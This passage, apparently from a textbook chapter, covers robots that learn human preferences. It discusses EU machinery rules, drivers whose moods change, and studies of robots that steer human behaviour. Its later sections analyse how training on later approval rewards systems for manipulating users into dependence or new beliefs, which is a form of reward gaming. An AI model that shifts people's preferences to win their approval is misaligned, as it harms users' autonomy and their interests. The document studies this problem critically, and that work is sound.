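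The calculation covers a brief collision but not an arm that traps someone's hand. Under impedance control, the force on a trapped hand grows as the planned path moves away from the hand. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a new plan that runs 1 metre from the hand produces a force of 100 newtons. Learning a new preference can therefore increase the force even if the speed limit stays the same.

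Most of the robots described so far would fall outside ISO 10218 if they were put to everyday use. The standard's first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots, aids for people with physical impairments, consumer products, and service robots in places open to the public. Manufacturers of these robots can still use its methods, but complying with ISO 10218 would not show that a feeding robot is safe for a patient.

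### Machines that keep learning after sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires special conformity assessment for safety components that use machine learning and have wholly or partly "self-evolving" behaviour, and for such systems built into a machine. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must carry out this assessment.

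Whether a program belongs in the category depends on what its learning controls. A program that adjusts a collision filter while the customer uses the robot probably performs a safety function, but one that only learns how high someone likes their cup doesn't. It is less clear whether the category includes a filter that the manufacturer tunes with machine learning and then freezes before sale.

The regulation also requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. This seems to allow users to adjust a robot's caution within the range the manufacturer has assessed. Using the A1 procedure in a customer's home would be hard to reconcile with this rule, because the program found the acceptable range partly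 by trying settings that the user then labelled unsafe. A manufacturer could run such trials before the sale, and the regulation exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes most motor vehicles, so it wouldn't cover a car that learns its passenger's driving style.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation on 27 July 2026 but didn't change the date from which the regulation applies. Machinery had also been subject to the technical requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The amendment moves those requirements into the Machinery Regulation through further rules that must apply by 2 August 2028. It also specifies that AI used only for convenience or similar purposes doesn't count as a safety component under the AI Act, unless its failure would endanger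 health and safety. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes that the effect will depend on what the further rules contain.

The European Union's regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. The cup-carrying arm that learned from pushes would have needed a display or signal for this, because its users couldn't see the new route before the arm followed it.

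## A driver in changing traffic: preferences that shift and robots that shift them

The program in the driving simulator learned one set of weights and used it in every kind of traffic. But a driver who lets one car merge may refuse the next after being held up twice. A program that assumes a fixed reward function has to treat one of those choices as a mistake. In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) modeled the driver with two sets of weights, one for each of two moods. Their program learns both sets and what moves the driver from one mood to the other. They call this combination reward dynamics.

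### Letting the situation unfold before asking

An ordinary query shows two short clips without any history, so the program has no information about the person's mood when they answer. A hierarchical query has three parts. First, the program shows a clip without a question, such as one in which the white car cuts in front of the orange car. It then shows two ways the orange car could continue, and the person picks one. Finally, it shows two continuations of the clip they picked, and they choose again.

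In the model, the driver's next mood depends on the clip they have just watched:

P(mood j) ∝ G × exp(βⱼ · Φ(last clip))

G measures how readily the driver moves from the current mood to mood j, regardless of what happens on the road. The weights βⱼ measure how useful mood j would have been in that clip. A calm driver who gets cut off may think that a more aggressive driver would have kept the gap closed, and so become more aggressive. The driver then answers according to the softmax choice model, using the weights for the new mood.

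Suppose a driver can either brake, which leaves a bigger gap, or speed up, which makes more progress. The reward for braking is 2 higher than the reward for speeding up when the driver is calm, and 2 lower when the driver is rushed. The driver is calm with probability 0.88 after a clip of an open road and 0.12 after the white car cuts in.

| Clip shown first | Probability of a calm mood | Probability of choosing to brake |
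|---|---|---|
| Open road | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| White car cuts in | 0.12 | 0.21 |

If a program with a single set of weights gets equal amounts of data from both situations, it records the driver braking half the time and infers that the driver doesn't care whether the car brakes.

Basu and colleagues tested only a simple version, with two moods and no built-in tendency to stay in either. The next mood depends only on the last clip, so after the same clip, an angry driver is no more likely than a calm one to be angry in the next. Even so, with five features, the program has to learn 15 numbers instead of five. The belief can also have several peaks, which makes sampling harder. The program chooses each query from a database of 10,000 by volume removal, though Bıyık notes that mutual information could replace it.

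Pairwise choices can't always reveal that there are several reward functions, as the banana and the three shelves showed. The opening clips give the program extra information, but Basu and colleagues leave open whether this is always enough to identify both sets of weights.

### Simulated drivers and real ones

In simulations with five different sets of true reward dynamics, the learned weights approached the true ones. The program learned one mood's weights faster when it chose its queries actively than when it chose them at random. It also learned a mood's weights faster if the simulated driver was in that mood more often. It could also learn from drivers who made mistakes, but it was slow to learn what triggers a change of mood.

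Basu and colleagues then recruited ten people. They used 50 hierarchical queries to build a shared starting belief that favoured legal driving, and refined it for each person. To check the result, they showed each person an opening clip and five ways to continue. Two showed the best driving under the weights learned for each mood, and the other three came from altered weights. People rated how much they would like to ride in each car, and the two learned versions scored highest.

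However, the average rewards under the weights for the two moods differed by only 6% to 12%, depending on the person, and the ratings showed no significant dependence on mood. The study supports the learned driving style but gives no evidence that drivers' preferences change with traffic. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for two distinct styles, and that a simulator may not make anyone angry. They also expect that the program would need more queries to separate two similar moods.

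### Why an answer changes

A person may answer the same question differently in March and in June for at least four reasons. The situation may have changed, they may have learned how the robot works, the questions may have given them an opinion they didn't have before, or the robot's behaviour may have changed what they do or want. A program can't easily tell these apart from the answers alone, although it should respond differently to each. If the situation has changed, both answers are correct and the program should keep both. If the person has learned how the robot works, the later answer is better informed. If the robot has influenced them, it isn't clear which answer should count.

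There is good evidence outside the driving study that preferences shift with context. Exoskeleton users' preferred settings changed gradually with walking speed, and blind people working with a guide robot relied on it more in noisy places. The second finding comes from *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026). Six people walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped robot in three weekly sessions. When a crowd or an object blocked the way, they could speak to bystanders themselves or press a button to have the robot do it. The table shows how often they chose the robot.

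| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| 2 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| 3 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Participant 1 wanted to do the same things as sighted people and saw no need for the robot to speak for him. He used the button in the second week because the museum was so loud that people often didn't hear him, and mostly stopped using it the week after. An average of his answers over the three weeks would not show that he used the button because of the noise.

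The same study offers some evidence that experience with a robot changes what people choose. Participant 5 said he had grown used to the robot and trusted it more. Over the three weeks, participants agreed more strongly that the robot, rather than they, should ask people to move (p = 0.0016). They also learned to interpret its movements. One woman gradually realised that the robot edged back and forth when it was searching for a path, so she waited instead of stepping in.

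Changes like these don't require a new reward function. Someone who only wants to get through the crowd will press the button more often once they know that the robot's voice carries further than theirs. Only their estimate of what the robot can do has changed. But the study had no comparison group, and the obstacles and crowds differed from week to week, so it can't separate the effects of practice from those of context. Either could explain why the average share left to the robot rose from 48% to 77% between the first two weeks and then stayed the same.

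A person who has never thought about how high a robot should carry a cup may form a preference because the robot asks. The evidence for this is much weaker. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), users set a dial between steering the robot themselves (0) and full autonomy (1). The dial started at 0.5, and its average setting stayed at or near 0.5 in 54% of 192 trials. These users may have wanted an equal share of control, or they may have accepted the starting value. The researchers suspect that many found the dial too demanding to use during the task. Varying the starting value would have helped distinguish these explanations.

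The order in which people try two systems may also affect which one they prefer. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), 32 people tried two systems, half in each order. Sixteen preferred the one they tried second, 13 preferred the first, and three had no preference, so order made little difference.

Neither study tested whether questions create preferences. A direct test would ask one group many questions and another group none, then give both the same choice. The effect would be hard to notice in the studies described so far because a person who forms an opinion early and sticks to it gives consistent answers, which the program predicts well.

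Robots can change what people do, at least for a while. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh et al., 2025), a simulated autonomous car earned reward for slowing down a human driver without crashing. It modelled each encounter as a game in which it moves first and the driver responds in their own best interest. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield to the car or pass it, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each had 36 encounters with the car. By the end, the online participants passed the car more often than at the start, and the drivers got further along the road (p < 0.001 for both). They had learned to ignore or avoid the car's manoeuvres. The drivers had first practised alone until they scored at expert level, so better car control probably doesn't explain their improvement.

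Sagheb and colleagues then looked for ways to make a robot's influence on people last. Eleven people crossed paths with a drone 25 times under each of two controllers. One controller always gave way at the same distance, while the other switched at random between giving way early and late so that people couldn't work out the drone's goal. The drone spent significantly less time backing away from people under the random controller. In a further study with 20 drivers, a car that modelled how people adapt also kept its influence better than the car that treated each encounter as a separate game.

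These experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show that a robot changed what anyone wanted. A person who lets an unpredictable drone go first may still want to go first. The experiments do show that robots can steer people over dozens of encounters, and that people resist. The drone's method is hard to reconcile with the European rule that some learning machines must communicate their planned actions.

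### When later approval is the score

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes what can go wrong if a robot does change what people want. In this paper, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which actions change the state of the world, so that actions can also change the person's reward function. They write θ for everything that affects how the person judges an action, including moods and beliefs. The robot's total score then depends on whose judgement counts at each step t:

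Σ R_θ(state, action), with θ taken from the start, from step t, or from the end

If the reward function never changes, the three versions are the same. If it does change, they may favour opposite behaviour.

Suppose a robot helps a user who can dress slowly and wants help only with the buttons. The robot can do just the buttons or dress the user completely. According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), earlier studies found that users can feel that fully autonomous assistive robots reduce their agency. After a week of being dressed completely, this user is out of practice and has come to accept the robot's help. After a week of doing most of the dressing themselves, they want their independence again. The user would score each week as follows.

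| User's current attitude | Robot does the buttons | Robot dresses the user |
|---|---|---|
| Wants independence | 2 | −4 |
| Accepts being dressed | 0 | 4 |

The user wants independence at the start. Over ten weeks, the totals are:

| Preferences used for scoring | Buttons only | Dressing the user every week |
|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 20 | −40 |
| Those in each week | 20 | 32 |
| Those at the end | 20 | 40 |

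Dressing the user scores −4 in the first week and +4 in each of the other nine if each week is judged by the user's attitude at the time. If every week is judged by their attitude at the end, the first week also counts as a success. A survey in the tenth week would show no problem, because under the softmax model the user would then choose being dressed over help with the buttons 98% of the time. At the start, they would have chosen help with the buttons more than 99% of the time.

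A robot can manipulate people without planning to, because training that rewards a policy for later approval will favour whatever behaviour earns more of it. Most of the robots in the earlier sections can't exploit this deliberately, because they plan one motion at a time and treat the learned weights as fixed. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning on months of user ratings could do so.

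Carroll and colleagues argue that some common training methods resemble these scoring rules. Learning a reward and then optimising it is like scoring by a person's initial preferences, and asking people to compare results afterwards is like scoring by their final ones. In their example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but once he has changed, he scores each further exposure at +100.

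We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the influence is bad. Suppose the dressing user had refused a walking frame out of pride, then was glad of it after a week. The table could be identical, yet most people would approve of the change. Participant 5 in the museum went from mostly speaking for himself to leaving all the speaking to the robot. That may be a loss of independence or a sensible use of the robot's loud voice, and his later approval isn't enough to tell us which.

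### Whose preferences should count?

Scoring by the preferences at the start protects the dressing user, but it also ignores legitimate changes of mind. Suppose arthritis makes the user want full help from the sixth week on. A robot that still does only the buttons scores 10 when each week is judged by the user's attitude that week, while one that switches to full help scores 30. The rule also protects the starting preferences whether or not they deserve it. If someone else has already talked the user into being dressed, the robot will keep dressing them.

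Having a robot follow a person's original preferences doesn't remove every incentive to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A robot that follows his original ambition will push him into that life and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

A robot could instead use the preferences the person would have developed without it. This accounts for changes caused by arthritis, but someone has to estimate what those preferences would have been. If the alternative is a hurried carer who does all the dressing, the user might have accepted being dressed anyway. The rule also excludes improvements that the robot could bring about, such as a patient regaining the confidence to walk.

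Shortening the robot's planning horizon removes some kinds of influence. In the dressing example, if the robot scores each week by the user's attitude in that week, influencing the user gives a higher total only when the robot plans at least five weeks ahead. At four weeks, the totals with and without influence are equal. But a robot with a short horizon can miss harm that appears later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts attention today and destroys trust afterwards. And if the robot scores by the user's final attitude instead, dressing the user scores higher even over a single week, by 4 to 2. A rehabilitation robot also has to plan over months to be of much use.

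A stricter rule allows the robot to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might come to have. If doing nothing means continuing to help with the buttons, the rule forbids dressing the user, because the independent user would score it lower. It would permit laying the clothes out within reach if the user liked that with either attitude. But the reward functions a person might have often conflict, and in many of the paper's examples the rule permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues compared eight scoring rules and found that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They used small invented examples with known reward functions, which can show that a rule can fail but not how often it would fail with real users.

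Asking for consent seems to avoid these difficulties because the user decides which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues come closest to this in suggesting that a reward function could also score the change from one set of preferences to another. Suppose the user's initial reward function includes a penalty of 20 for becoming someone who accepts being dressed. The robot's total for dressing them over ten weeks falls from 32 to 12, so it keeps to the buttons. But over 20 weeks, changing the user's preferences gains 32, which outweighs the penalty. Consent therefore works better as a condition the robot must meet than as a penalty it can make up for later.

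Even as a condition, consent has weaknesses. The way the robot asks may influence the answer, as the dial that started at 0.5 may have done. The robot may also ask for one small change at a time, so that earlier changes have already altered the person who answers each new request. And people may not notice that they have changed. *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) found that drivers who preferred a car more timid than themselves mistakenly thought they were choosing their own style.

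A reasonable compromise for a dressing robot is to let the user choose the level of help each morning and not to train the robot on months of the user's approval. Hata and colleagues suggest something similar for their guide robot, which could offer a choice between taking a detour and asking people to move. Choosing each time lets users respond to context and change their minds, and the dressing robot isn't rewarded for making its user more dependent. But a user who chooses full help every morning may still eventually become unable to dress with less.
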